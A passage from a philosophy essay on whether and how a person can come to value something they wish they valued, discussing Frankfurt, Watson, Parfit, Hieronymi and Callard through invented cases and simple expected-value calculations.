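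The defender could then add, following Frankfurt, that the person must also want the desire to guide what they do. This excludes the curious man, who has no wish to take heroin, but it does not exclude Giang. He may want a taste for frivolity for its own sake, and he certainly wants it to guide him, so on this account he already values frivolity, even though jokes still bore him. Lewis can reply that Giang already has the value and lacks only the desire. But then we need another word for what Giang hopes to gain from Gail's company, which most people would call valuing frivolity.

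The proposal also has difficulty with people who care deeply about something and wish they did not. A doctor might care so much about her patients that she loses weeks of sleep over each death. She thinks her grief is appropriate, and she stays late to check on people who are no longer her responsibility. She also wishes she didn't care, because caring is ruining her health and marriage. She obviously values her patients' lives. But if her only desire about this concern is to lose it, Lewis's proposal implies that she does not value them.

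Lewis could answer that she wants to care less, not to stop caring, or that underneath her exhaustion she is still glad to be someone who cares. This may be true of many people in her position. But her grief, and what she does because of it, are enough to show that she values her patients' lives, whether or not it is true of her. So wanting to desire something seems neither sufficient nor necessary for valuing it. Lewis's account works best for his opening case, an addict who has a strong desire and rejects it.

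### Why a second-order desire should speak for the agent

Frankfurt claimed that the unwilling addict's second-order volition shows where the addict himself stands. Watson asked why it should. The volition is a desire too, and adding it to the conflict is, he wrote, "just to increase the number of contenders". Someone could be a wanton about their second-order desires, having several and not caring which won. If a third-order desire is supposed to settle the matter, the same question arises about that desire and about every higher-order desire after it.

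Pettigrew describes a reader who would like to prefer Virginia Woolf to spy fiction but thinks this wish is mere snobbery. The reader's second-order desire does not reflect what he values. Frankfurt himself accepted that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. He wrote that these volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences.

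Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He accepted that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit, and that perhaps only common sense and fatigue keep people from extending it. But he argued that a person can end the series without being arbitrary by identifying decisively with a desire, because that commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. A man who wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to work has decided that no further question remains about whether he wants to want this. Watson replied that if deciding means only refusing to go any higher, then stopping is still arbitrary. If it means something more, then the commitment makes stopping non-arbitrary, and the orders of desire don't contribute to the explanation.

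Smith makes a related point by comparing his concern for justice with his dislike of constant grinning. He would happily get rid of the dislike if someone gave him a method and a motive, but he would not treat his concern for justice that way. He finds it unsatisfying to explain this difference by saying that he also dislikes the thought of being someone who doesn't care about justice, because a version of himself who cared only about himself could dislike the actual Smith in the same way. Adding more attitudes does not make the original one less arbitrary. Smith thinks we want a justification for caring about justice.

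Frankfurt himself later called his account "terribly obscure" in *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, as Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. The later paper compares identifying with a desire to checking a sum. A person who has added up a column of figures could check the answer, then check the check, and so on for ever. They can reasonably stop once they are confident that the answer is right, because they then expect further checks to agree with it. In the same way, someone who has firmly decided about a desire can expect that thinking about it again would only confirm the decision.

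This explains how a person can stop without being arbitrary, but it relies heavily on the comparison with arithmetic. A sum has a correct answer that doesn't depend on who is checking, which is why confidence that further checks would agree is worth something. It is less clear what someone is checking when they examine a desire. If they are checking whether the thing they desire is worth having, the desire gets its standing from a judgement about that thing's worth. If they are only checking whether they would go on endorsing the desire, a stubborn person would pass easily.

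Frankfurt later moved away from decisions as well. In *The Faintest Passion*, he explained identification as being satisfied with a desire, meaning roughly that one has no inclination to change it. This avoids a regress, because lacking an inclination does not require a further desire. Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare stress that identification in this later work means acceptance. A person can therefore identify with a desire that they consider trivial or do not approve of. James Stacey Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, objects that the account still rests on the attitudes of the person whose identification is in question. Frankfurt's aims had also changed. According to Scanlon, his articles shifted from asking which desires belong to a person, as a condition of moral appraisal, to describing wholeheartedness as an ideal of psychological health.

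Acceptance in this sense would not tell us much about Giang. If he stopped being unhappy about his severity and simply got used to it, he would be satisfied with it, but he could still think Gail's balance is better.

### Watson's alternative

Watson proposed in 1975 that the important difference is between sources of motivation rather than between orders of desire. A person's valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with their factual beliefs, leads them to judge what to do, all things considered. Their motivational system is the set of considerations that actually moves them to act. The two overlap a great deal, since a person who was never inclined to act on a supposed value would not really have that value. But the two systems can differ, and then people do things that they do not think worth doing.

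One of Watson's examples is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He sees no value in doing this, not even a small value outweighed by other considerations, but he wants to do it anyway. In other cases, people value what they want, but want it more strongly than they value it. Desires other than hunger, lust and anger can also conflict with a person's judgement. For example, a person may feel a strong aversion to divorce because of their upbringing, while seeing no reason to stay married.

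Watson thinks this ends the regress, because nobody can stand back from all of their values at once. A person can reject one principle only on the basis of others they still accept. Watson's account also explains why the unwilling addict's second-order volition seems to express his own standpoint. The addict judges that the drug is not worth taking, and his reasons for refraining are also reasons for wanting to act on his desire to refrain. The volition has its standing because it comes from this judgement, not because it is second-order. The account also fits the physician, who thinks that having the craving would be useful but sees nothing good in the drug.

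Watson also says that deliberation usually starts with what to do rather than with which of our desires we would like to act on. This seems true of most choices. Giang's choice is an exception, because he is considering his evenings with Gail partly for what they would do to his values. But he can still approach it in Watson's way, by asking whether seriousness deserves the weight he gives it.

There are two reasons not to accept the whole proposal. The first is that it relies on Watson's early view of valuing as judging good, which Hanna's case counts against. We can keep his explanation of why some second-order desires have authority without accepting that view. The second is that people's judgements may be the product of conditioning. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson objects that the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth, might have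 exactly the second-order volitions Frankfurt describes, and act on them. He adds in a footnote that the same difficulty applies to his own account, since the state could just as easily have conditioned their judgements.

### Whether the wish is only a conflict among existing values

Some people doubt that wanting different values is a distinct attitude. According to a view that often comes up in informal discussions of rationality, anyone who wants their values to change simply has values that already conflict. For example, people who wish they ate less care more about eating less at a conscious level, but more about eating at a less conscious level. On this view, they have no higher standpoint from which to judge both.

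Some reports of second-order preferences probably deserve this treatment, or a harsher one. A smoker who says he would prefer not to want cigarettes may only think that this is a respectable thing to want. The view also fits the unwilling addict quite well. Frankfurt gives him two conflicting first-order desires, and Watson's objection seems to help the deflationist because it makes the second-order volition one more desire among the rest. But the wanton addict can have the same two first-order desires, and the two men still differ. If the deflationist counts the unwilling addict's judgement that the drug isn't worth taking as just another desire, the two men differ only in how many desires they have. Watson, however, concluded from his objection that a judgement of worth is not simply one more desire.

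The physician does not fit the deflationary view. He wishes to crave the drug because he already values helping his patients, but this value does not conflict with his desire to stay off the drug, and he can satisfy both. The smoker in the table does not fit either. He has a single consistent ranking of the three possibilities, and it gives him a reason to want a different preference. His difficulty is that the outcome he ranks highest is unlikely. The deflationist may therefore be right that a wish for other values always grows out of something the person already cares about or believes, but that does not mean the person's values conflict.

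Whether the view fits Giang depends on why he wants to change. If he values his friends, and his contempt for their jokes hurts them, then two of his existing values conflict, and the deflationist has described him correctly. But his wish may come only from his judgement that Gail weighs seriousness and frivolity better than he does. To find a conflict of values there, the deflationist has to count this judgement as one of Giang's values. That assumes that believing that something is valuable is the same as valuing it, and Hanna's case gives us reason to reject this assumption.

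Another argument for the view is that nobody can wholeheartedly want a particular change in their values without already having made it. On this argument, if I wholeheartedly wanted to eat more fish, I would already be eating more. I can still consistently want to eat whatever future research recommends, because I don't yet know what that is. The argument is plausible for actions that are up to me, such as buying fish. But I can wholeheartedly want to enjoy fish, buy it every week, and still dislike the taste.

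## Wanting other values without the means to change

Someone who buys fish every week but still dislikes it may have excellent reasons for wanting to enjoy it. Perhaps their doctor recommends it and everyone else at home loves it. But neither reason is about how fish tastes. Some of Giang's reasons for wanting Gail's balance are similar. If he valued frivolity a little more, he would be happier with himself and easier to be around. He would get these benefits from valuing frivolity even if frivolity itself were worth nothing.

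### Reasons to value a thing and reasons to want to value it

Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, distinguishes object-given reasons for a desire, which come from facts about the thing a person wants, from state-given reasons, which come from facts about having the desire. His example is wanting someone's suffering to end. The end of the suffering would be good in itself and would let the person enjoy life again, and both facts give object-given reasons to want it. The sufferer may also find our sympathy comforting, which gives us a state-given reason. In Giang's case, an object-given reason to value frivolity would have to come from the merits of frivolity, such as the delight of a well-timed joke.

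In ordinary life people often have both kinds of reason at once, so philosophers use artificial cases to separate them. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, imagine an evil demon who will punish us severely unless we admire him. His threat gives us a strong reason to want to admire him, but it doesn't make him admirable. They also give the more realistic example of a hedonist who thinks that only pleasure is good for its own sake, but notices that people who pursue only pleasure get less of it. She would have more pleasure if she cared about knowledge or freedom for its own sake. She therefore has a state-given reason to value things that, according to her own theory, are not valuable in that way.

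The demon also causes a problem for Parfit's wording. The demon's readiness to punish us is a fact about the object of our admiration, so it seems to give an object-given reason. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that we can restate any feature of an attitude as a feature of its object. If admiring a saucer of mud would be useful, then the mud has the feature of being something it would be useful to admire. The demon's readiness to punish us is a real feature of him, so we can't dismiss it as artificial, as we could the mud's. It is safer to say, as above, that object-given reasons come from a thing's merits. This would not satisfy philosophers who want to define value in terms of reasons for attitudes, but Giang is not trying to define value, so he can take merits for granted.

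### Hieronymi on attitudes that answer a question

Suppose someone takes the demon's threat seriously and does her best to admire him. She tells herself that he is punctual and keeps his word. However frightened she is, she will probably find that she is looking for things to admire without admiring him.

In *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005), Pamela Hieronymi explains why this sort of attempt fails. In her example, your life depends on giving convincing testimony that the butler is guilty, but you don't believe he is, and you are a terrible liar. You can be completely certain that believing him guilty would save your life and still not come to believe that he is guilty.

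Hieronymi starts from the idea that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. For some attitudes, settling a question amounts to having the attitude. If you settle whether the butler did it, and your answer is yes, you thereby believe that he did. His desire for revenge bears on that question, but the danger to your life bears only on whether it would be good to believe he did it. If you find the danger convincing, you conclude that believing him guilty would be good. You might then want to believe it, or look for a hypnotist, without having taken any view about whether he is guilty.

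Intentions work the same way. A government might see that an intention to retaliate would deter an attack, without thinking that it should retaliate if the attack came. Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, argues that we cannot intend at will, just as we cannot believe at will. We can, however, perform actions at will, as well as some mental activities, such as imagining or supposing something. For example, you could imagine that there was no heaven just because someone paid you to.

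Hieronymi hopes, but is not certain, that her account also applies to the attitudes involved in valuing, such as admiration. One of her reasons is that if we could admire things at will, our admiration could not express a conviction that they had value. This seems right, because if Giang could switch his admiration for Gail on and off for a fee, she could not learn anything from it about what he thought of her.

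But Hanna's case makes it difficult to say which question valuing would answer. She thinks the Icelandic sagas are great but doesn't care about them, so she has settled whether they are good without coming to value them. The most likely explanation is that settling a question is not enough for valuing, because the emotions may not follow. Giang therefore has two difficulties. The benefits of valuing frivolity bear on the wrong question, and even if good object-given reasons convinced him that banter was worthwhile, it might still bore him. Hieronymi's argument explains only the first difficulty.

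Some philosophers think we have more control than this. Steup (2017), in *Believing intentionally*, argues that people with reasons for and against a belief can deliberate about what attitude to take, and then take it because they have decided to. This is plausible for a juror with mixed evidence, but it offers less hope to someone whose only reason to believe the butler is guilty is a threat.

### Whether the benefits are genuine reasons

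If people cannot come to admire the demon because of his threat, we might conclude that the threat is not a reason to admire him. Parfit prefers to regard state-given reasons for a desire as object-given reasons to want that desire and try to have it. Persson defends a similar view by asking which response a reason directly justifies when someone reasons from it. Reasoning from the demon's threat leads directly to wanting to admire him, not to admiring him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers on this side think their opponents confuse reasons to desire something with reasons to get oneself to desire it.

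Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in a reply that Hieronymi cites with approval, point out that useful effects give us reasons for actions, and ask why they should not also give us reasons for attitudes. Hieronymi agrees that if a reason is just something that counts in favour of an attitude, then the benefits of having the attitude are reasons for it. But she thinks they are the wrong kind of reason, and that we need to explain why. A supporter of this reply could add that Persson describes how people respond to reasons, not which reasons they have.

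Mark Schroeder argues in *State-Given Reasons* that some facts about having an attitude affect whether the attitude is rational. In one example, he is wondering whether to drive to Los Angeles tomorrow. The trip is worthwhile only if his brother will be there, and his brother will call later to say. He is 90 per cent confident that the answer will be yes, but even a 10 per cent risk of missing his brother means that, on his present information, he should stay at home. Yet it would be odd to form a firm intention to stay at home when he expects to have to change his mind after the call. The coming call is a reason against having that intention now, but not a reason against staying at home.

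His examples are about remaining undecided, so they don't show that a threat can make admiration rational. But a similar point could apply to Giang. If he were about to spend a week with Gail's friends, he would have a reason to put off making up his mind about frivolity, and this reason would not count for or against frivolity.

The dispute affects how we should judge someone who has tried to change and failed. If the benefits of valuing frivolity are reasons to value it, then Giang still lacks an attitude he has reason to have, however hard he has tried. If they are only reasons to want to value it and to try, he has responded to them fully. Hieronymi discusses a related case, which she credits to Philip Pettit, in which having a belief would be good but nothing could bring it about. She is inclined to say that the benefits justify the belief only in the sense that you would be justified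 in bringing it about if you could. On either view, a person acts on a state-given reason by looking for a way to change.

### Three obstacles to change

People who say they cannot change their values may lack direct control over them, have found no method that works, or have a method that would violate their current values.

Giang cannot value frivolity just by deciding to, but he can take indirect steps, such as phoning Gail. Almost everyone who wants other values is in the same position, since, as McHugh and Way observe, attitudes are rarely if ever under our voluntary control. That is not much of a reason to give up. People cannot fall asleep just by deciding to either, but they can make sleep more likely by going to bed and turning off the light.

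Take Ines, a retired engineer who wants to care about poetry as her late husband did. She has gone to a reading group for two years, taken a course and learned a dozen poems by heart. She can tell a good line from a clumsy one, but she has never wanted to open a book of poems when nobody expected her to. The unwilling addict, who wants to lose his craving, is in a similar position. Ines knows that these methods haven't worked, but she can't be sure that no method would. How long she should continue depends on how often such methods succeed and what else she could do with her evenings.

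Ruth never tells lies, even polite ones. She thinks her brother balances honesty and kindness better than she does, and she would like to care slightly less about strict honesty. He suggests that she practise by praising a dull dinner or admiring an ugly haircut, which would probably work. But by her current values, each remark would wrong the person she said it to, and no later improvement in her character would make up for that. Giang's current values also count against his method, but he can accept a wasted evening for the sake of something else, whereas Ruth thinks she must not lie at all.

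Ruth can want to change even though she refuses to tell the practice lies that would change her. People often want something and refuse to do what it would take to get it. A student can want to pass an exam and still refuse to cheat. If a long holiday with her brother would have the same effect without any practice lies, Ruth might go. Whether she should set her scruple aside depends on whether the change should be judged by her current values or by the ones she wants to have.

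### Following an example and taking advice

Giang, Ines and Ruth all have to decide what to do while they still have their current values. Suppose Giang's friends invite him to dinner on Friday. He could act on his current values and stay at home with a serious book. He would do this wholeheartedly and would probably enjoy it. But he thinks his current values give frivolity too little weight, so he has some reason not to let them decide every Friday.

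He could instead do what he would do if he already had Gail's balance, and join in the jokes. Or he could do what someone with Gail's balance would advise, knowing that he lacks it. The two can differ, as Michael Smith showed in *Internal Reasons* (1995) with his own version of Watson's angry squash player. If the player were calm after his defeat, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But he is not calm, and if he got that close he would hit him. A calm version of himself would advise him to smile and leave the court. The adviser cares about the same things as the man who would shake hands, but he takes the player's anger into account.

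Giang could make a similar mistake at dinner by copying Gail. She teases a friend about his new car, and he laughs because he knows she is enjoying his company. Giang is witty enough to make the same joke, but if he made it while thinking the conversation was a waste of time, his contempt might show and hurt the friend. Someone with Gail's balance who knew Giang well might advise him to go, ask about the car, and leave before he became impatient. The advice could change as Giang changed. It might also include some imitation, if joking now and then would help him acquire the taste.

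Ines's case shows that advice can be useful even if she never comes to care about poetry. A lover of poetry would spend a weekend at the local festival. A sensible adviser would not send Ines, because she would be bored and the festival would be no better for her presence. But the adviser might well tell her to keep up her husband's subscription to a small poetry press. If poetry is worth caring about, it is probably worth supporting, and the subscription does some good whether or not she reads the books.

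Giang's main practical difficulty is working out what the adviser would say. He finds it hard to understand why anyone values frivolity, so he could easily get this wrong. Asking Gail would help.

Unlike the squash player's desire to hit his opponent, Giang's impatience with jokes comes from what he values. The player's desire comes from a passing rage, so an adviser can treat it simply as a danger to work around. An adviser who treated Giang's impatience the same way would be assuming that Giang's current values were mistaken.

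### Starting something one may not finish

Some choices depend on what a person will do later, when they may still lack the values they want. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986) contains a well-known example. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book, and he is the best person for the job. It would be best for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which would be worse than letting someone else do it. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought to decline.

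Consider a case with the same structure. Dana doesn't care much about lonely people, but she would like to care about them as her sister does. A charity asks her to visit an elderly man every Sunday for a year. By her preferred values, volunteering and persisting would score 10. Volunteering and then quitting would score 0, because the man would have got used to her visits and then lost them. Declining would score 5, because the charity would find another visitor who suited him less well. If p is the probability that Dana would persist if she volunteered, the expected score of volunteering is

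10 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 10p

Volunteering is better than declining only if 10p is greater than 5, which means that p, the chance that she would persist, must be more than one half. If p is 0.3, volunteering scores 3 and she should decline. If p is 0.8, volunteering scores 8 and she should volunteer.

Dana's sister already has these values and would almost certainly persist, so volunteering scores nearly 10 for her. If Dana followed her sister's example, she would volunteer regardless of her own chance of persisting. But if that chance was 0.3, her sister should advise her to decline, even though the two of them would score every outcome the same way.

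Dana may be able to improve her options. Suppose the charity let her visit with an experienced volunteer who would continue if she stopped, so that quitting would do less harm. If quitting scored 4 instead of 0, volunteering would be better when 10p + 4(1 − p) > 5, or when p is more than one sixth. With a 0.3 chance of persisting, she should then volunteer.

Many people think that this kind of reasoning excuses weakness. If Dana quit, she would do so because she preferred to stay at home on Sundays, though nothing prevented her from going. It seems wrong that she can escape a duty to volunteer by predicting that she won't bother to carry it out. By the same reasoning, the less reliable people are, the less they have to take on. Philosophers called possibilists hold that Dana ought to volunteer because doing so is part of the best course open to her over time, which is to volunteer now and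 persist later. Jackson and Pargetter also accept an odd consequence of their view. If Dana would quit, she ought to volunteer and persist, and yet she ought not to volunteer.

But declining does not excuse the fact that Dana would have quit if she had accepted. Her sister could agree that she was right to decline and still criticise her for being someone who would let the man down. If Dana volunteered to avoid that criticism and then quit, he would be the one who suffered.

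The objection does show that she has to be careful in estimating p, her chance of persisting. Since she doesn't much want to visit anyone, she may be tempted to underestimate it. She would do better to look at what happened the last few times she made a promise like this. Her chance of persisting is also partly up to her, unlike the chance of rain. If a firm decision today would get her through the year, she can choose to volunteer and persist, and 10 is better than 5. The calculation is meant for someone whose good resolutions wear off, as the professor's do.

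### When a person's current values are better

Advice from someone with our preferred values is only as good as those values. Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) discusses a boy who thinks he should have values much worse than his own. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery. Huck has accepted the belief of the adults around him that Jim is Miss Watson's property. His conscience troubles him because he thinks he is helping to steal from a woman who never did him any harm, and he sets off to report Jim. But when two men looking for runaway slaves ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck can't go through with it and says the man is white. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

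Huck may not want to hold the values of the adults around him, but he certainly thinks he ought to. A boy who fully held them would have reported Jim. An adviser who held them and knew how fond Huck was of Jim would have been worse, because he might have told Huck to hand Jim over quickly, without talking to him first. Jim is safer because Huck acts on the values he has and can't adopt the ones he thinks he should have.

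Bennett describes Huck as torn between sympathy for Jim and a bad morality. This might suggest that Huck has only a kind impulse, like the squash player's violent one, and not better values. Nomy Arpaly disagrees in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). She thinks that as Huck spends time with Jim and hears about his hopes and fears, he comes to see Jim as a person like himself. Jim's humanity is a good moral reason to help him, and Huck responds to it, although he would not call it a moral reason. Arpaly's reading seems closer to the story, since one burst of sympathy would not explain why Huck keeps protecting Jim. If she is right, Huck values Jim despite his stated principles, much as Rafael values football while sincerely calling it worthless.

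Giang's impatience with jokes could likewise be better than he thinks. Perhaps his friends' humour is mostly at the expense of people who aren't there, and he has noticed this without putting it into words. He and Huck both have feelings that conflict with what they think they should value, so Giang can't tell from the conflict alone whether to trust the feeling or the judgement, but he can look at where each comes from. Huck's loyalty comes from knowing Jim well, while his principles come from people who never tried to know him. Giang's judgement, however, seems better informed than his impatience. He thinks well of Gail's balance because he has watched how she lives, and he admits that he doesn't understand what she sees in frivolity. This gives him some reason to trust his judgement, unless he finds that the jokes really are cruel.

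## Acquiring new values on purpose

Even if Giang trusts his judgement that Gail has the better balance, he can't come to value frivolity just by deciding to. People who want to change their values try to do so indirectly, by changing their habits, surroundings or bodies.

### Practice, company, ritual and medicine

Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just things, as they learn an instrument by playing it. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (Wolfson, 2024) cites Myles Burnyeat's reading, on which practice also teaches people what is good about what they practise. Friends can tell you that skiing is enjoyable, but you learn this in a stronger sense only by skiing and coming to enjoy it.

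Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, describes how he came to value running. He used to hate it and wanted to stop throughout every run. But he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge, so he deliberately tried to make himself enjoy it. Running became easier, which removed much of what he had disliked. He also began to notice things he had missed, such as a sense of control over his own tiredness. Eventually he loved running for its own sake.

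Other people can make practice easier. Giang can't practice banter much on his own, and Gail can show him what enjoying it looks like. The drawback is that spending time with others can also give people values they didn't seek, as it did with Rafael and football.

Blaise Pascal recommended acting as if one already had the attitude one wants. In the *Pensées*, published posthumously in 1670, he imagines a man who accepts that he ought to bet on God's existence but cannot believe. Pascal tells him to copy people who once had the same problem and began by behaving like believers, taking holy water and having masses said. Pascal thinks the man's passions hold him back more than any lack of proof, and that habit will weaken them. He also promises that the man will become honest, humble, grateful and generous, so he is offering a way to change values as well as beliefs.

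In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster discusses a problem with acquiring beliefs this way. If the convert remembers that he believes only because he set out to, he has a reason to doubt his belief, so the plan works best if he also forgets having made it. Remembering seems to be less of a problem with values. Katsafanas remembers exactly how he made himself run, and this doesn't spoil running for him, because he can now see what is good about it. He would be more like the convert if he had talked himself into liking running but could find nothing good about it.

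Medical treatment can change a desire without practice. Naltrexone, for example, reduces alcohol cravings in some people. Such treatment might be enough for the unwilling addict, but it would not help Ines, who wants to become interested in poetry. *Aspiration*, a book review in The Philosophers' Magazine, mentions a common assumption that people choose to be changed in a single decision and that the change then happens by itself. Taking a drug can work that way, but anyone relying on practice has to decide again each week to turn up.

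Some states are hard to reach even indirectly, because trying to reach them gets in the way. Elster calls them essentially by-products of doing something else, and his examples include sleep and spontaneity. Enjoying frivolity may be another. If Giang spent dinner checking whether he was having fun, he probably wouldn't be. He would do better to take an interest in what his friends were saying.

### When desires adapt by themselves

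Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, an unnoticed change in a person's desires to fit what is available. He contrasts it with character planning, in which people shape their desires deliberately, as the Stoics recommended.

After two years of failing to care about poetry, Ines might come to think that poetry was always overrated. She would feel better, without realising that her failure had changed her opinion. Or she might admit that poetry was beyond her and set about learning to love her husband's garden instead. She would then feel better because of something she had done on purpose.

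It can be difficult to tell from the inside whether you planned a change in your desires or adapted without noticing, but Elster describes some differences. People whose desires adapt unnoticed tend to run down what they cannot have, as the fox does with the grapes, whereas people who plan tend to look for more in what they can have. Unnoticed adaptation can also go too far, so that people stop wanting things they could have had. And it is likely to reverse when circumstances change. If a gifted teacher moved in next door and Ines suddenly thought poetry was wonderful again, her low opinion of it probably came from its having been out of reach. If she had read widely and concluded that most poems were bad, the teacher's arrival would affect her opinion less.

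Planning of this kind still serves something the person already wants, such as relief from frustration. By contrast, when Ines first joined the reading group, she already had access to poetry and was trying to care about it for its own sake.

### Callard's music student

The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the term "aspiration" for the work a person does, for reasons, to come to value something new. *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard, 2017) contrasts aspiration with self-cultivation, using two changes in her own life. One was that she gave up vegetarianism after visiting relatives in Hungary, because refusing the meat they had cooked conflicted with her commitment to being a good guest. She even tried to enjoy the meat, because she thought good guests take pleasure in what their hosts offer. This was self-cultivation, since she already valued hospitality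 and could see in advance what she would gain.

Her decision to begin a doctorate in Classics was different. If asked what she hoped to get from it, she would have said something vague about a fulfilling life. But she saw enough good in a classicist's life to want to learn more, so she worked through thousands of pages of translation and learned Italian in order to go to Rome and speak Latin there. In time she began to feel grateful to the scribes who had copied the texts, and responsible for keeping the texts alive for others. Her career as a classicist was brief, but she had begun to value something she could not have described when she started.

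Callard's best-known example is a student in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas calls her Jane and a classmate Brad. Brad wants a good grade and doesn't care whether he learns to appreciate music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would reject any way of getting one that didn't also help her appreciate music for its own sake. Because symphonies still bore her, she promises herself chocolate if she keeps listening, pinches herself to stay awake, and arranges to meet a friend at the concert hall so that she can't go to a film instead. Someone who loved music wouldn't need to do any of this. Jane also can't say, to her own satisfaction, what she hopes to get out of the class.

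### Whether a new value can be one's own work

Suppose Jane succeeds and comes to value music. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) raises a dilemma about whether this could be Jane's own doing, which she adapts from Galen Strawson's attack on the idea of moral responsibility.

If Jane's new value follows from values she already had, she has only worked out what those values require and has not acquired a new one. Perhaps she values relaxation and has realised that music would relax her. If the new value does not follow from her old ones, it seems to have come from somewhere else, such as a whim or the influence of a persuasive roommate, in which case Jane did not bring about the change herself.

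One reply is that Jane would be doing something substantial even in the first case, especially if she used to hate music. But she could have given up relaxation instead of her hatred, so her choice needs explaining. If she cared more about relaxation, the change still follows from what she valued before. If nothing explains her choice, it was arbitrary. Callard accepts that working out what an old value requires could take years and change someone a great deal. But we would still have to explain how Jane came to value relaxation, and the same dilemma applies there. If we keep going back, we reach a child too young to have shaped herself.

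Jane also cannot solve the problem by approving of the new value. Suppose she reviews everything else she cares about and concludes that she ought to value music. Callard points out that Jane has then changed her judgement about what she ought to value but does not yet value anything new. If she used that judgement as a reason to work on acquiring the value, she would be cultivating something she had already chosen on the basis of her old values.

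Callard thinks many accounts of how people shape their own lives leave out learning to value something new. Jean Hampton, for example, describes an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager and finally left Wall Street for clown school. He had to resist his parents and the expectations of people around him, but he already valued clowning.

### Callard's answer

Callard's solution is that people can have an inkling of a value before they fully grasp it. In *Proleptic Reasons* (Callard 2016), she calls the reasons such people have "proleptic", meaning anticipatory. A proleptic reason has two faces. In Jane's case, the nearer face is what appeals to her now, such as the grade or the chocolate. The further face is the value of music as she will appreciate it if she succeeds.

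According to Callard, these are two sides of a single reason. If Jane said that she was listening because music is valuable in itself, she would be claiming to love it more than she does. If she mentioned only the grade, she would be giving Brad's reason, not her own. If she had two separate reasons, she would already love music, and it would be odd for her to take a music appreciation class.

This answers the dilemma by meeting two requirements. Jane's new value must not depend on the values she has now, or it would not be new. Her present and later selves must also be connected, with one getting its standards from the other. These requirements conflict only if the later self has to get her standards from the earlier one. In Callard's account, the later Jane, who loves music, sets the standard, and the present Jane is an imperfect version of her who is trying to live up to it.

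Callard says this account does not require the future to cause the past, because Jane's present thoughts and desires can cause her actions in the ordinary way. Only the standard for judging those thoughts and desires lies in the future. Callard also accepts that Jane cannot step outside her own character to change it. People are often compared to sailors who have to rebuild their boat at sea, using only what is on board. But Callard points out that the sailors need not end up with the same boat, and could gradually turn a rowing boat into a trireme.

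Callard argues that we would still have to appeal to Jane's later appreciation even if we said that music itself, which was valuable before she enrolled, sets the standard. Her reason is that pinching yourself at a concert is normally a sign that you don't appreciate the music. It counts as a response to the value of music only because it is a stage on the way to listening without pinching yourself. Callard adds that it makes little difference whether we say Jane is guided by her later self or by the value, since for this purpose Callard understands a self in terms of its values.

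The reply shows that we have to mention Jane's later appreciation to understand what she is doing, but not that the later Jane makes the effort worthwhile. Suppose the class had conditioned its students to be enraptured by the hum of a refrigerator. The later Jane would approve of her training, and the present Jane would have lived up to her perfectly. Most of us would still think the effort had been wasted, because there is so little in the hum to appreciate. So it matters whether the later Jane or the value of the thing itself sets the standard, and the value of the thing seems the better candidate.

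### Whether ordinary reasons are enough

Katsafanas doubts that we need a new kind of reason to explain Jane's case. When he was learning to enjoy running, he always had ordinary reasons for the next run, and he gained more as he got fitter and noticed more. His effort to strengthen his weak desire to run would be puzzling if that desire had to explain it alone, but his other desires can help explain it.

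Katsafanas also doubts that a reason with two inseparable parts must be a special kind of reason. A good athlete wants to win, and he wants an opponent who might beat him. Beating children wouldn't satisfy him, and neither would making the game harder by putting stones in his socks. His two aims modify each other, and nobody finds this mysterious. People also commonly act without fully understanding their goals. Jane can say that music seems valuable to her, that people she respects love it, and that she would like to understand why. Katsafanas thinks this is an intelligible reason to take a class.

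Wolfson retells the story so that the student is interested in music from the beginning. She may have heard a piece that both baffled and intrigued her, or watched friends listening with an absorption she had never felt. She enrols to find out what they hear. When the homework is dull, she thinks back to what first interested her. She might also give the class a fair try and decide that music is not for her. Wolfson complains that Callard talks about a partial grasp of the value but then describes a student with no grasp of it, whose current reasons are unconnected with music and whose other reasons will come only later. He suspects that this student feels guilty about not liking something she thinks she ought to like, and guilt would also be an ordinary reason.

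Callard could respond that appealing to ordinary reasons raises the dilemma again. In her 2016 paper she argues that learning to value something in a new way can't be analysed as satisfying values one already has. If Jane goes to concerts out of curiosity, and she already valued satisfying her curiosity, her love of music would seem to be a further consequence of that old value.

But this confuses Jane's reason for going to concerts with her reason for valuing what she hears there. She goes out of curiosity. If she comes to love a Schubert quartet, she loves it for the way it sounds, and she will probably go on loving it after her curiosity is satisfied. Her love of music does not follow from her curiosity, but it is not an accident either, because she kept choosing to go and pay attention. Like anyone who learns something, she did not choose what she would find. Jane can act on state-given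 reasons until she is able to appreciate the object-given ones, and this answer to the dilemma relies only on the difference between the two.

Decision theory may also be kinder to Jane than Callard expects. Hartman's review *Aspiration* (2018) gives the student's name as Gina and explains that, by the standards of decision theory, her choice looks irrational, because another course in psychology would satisfy her current desires much better. But that depends on what she thinks she might gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the psychology course would certainly be worth 6 to her. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the music class would give her what her friends get from music, which she values at 20, and a 70 per cent chance that it would be tedious and worth only 1. The expected utility of the music class is

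0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 1 = 6.7

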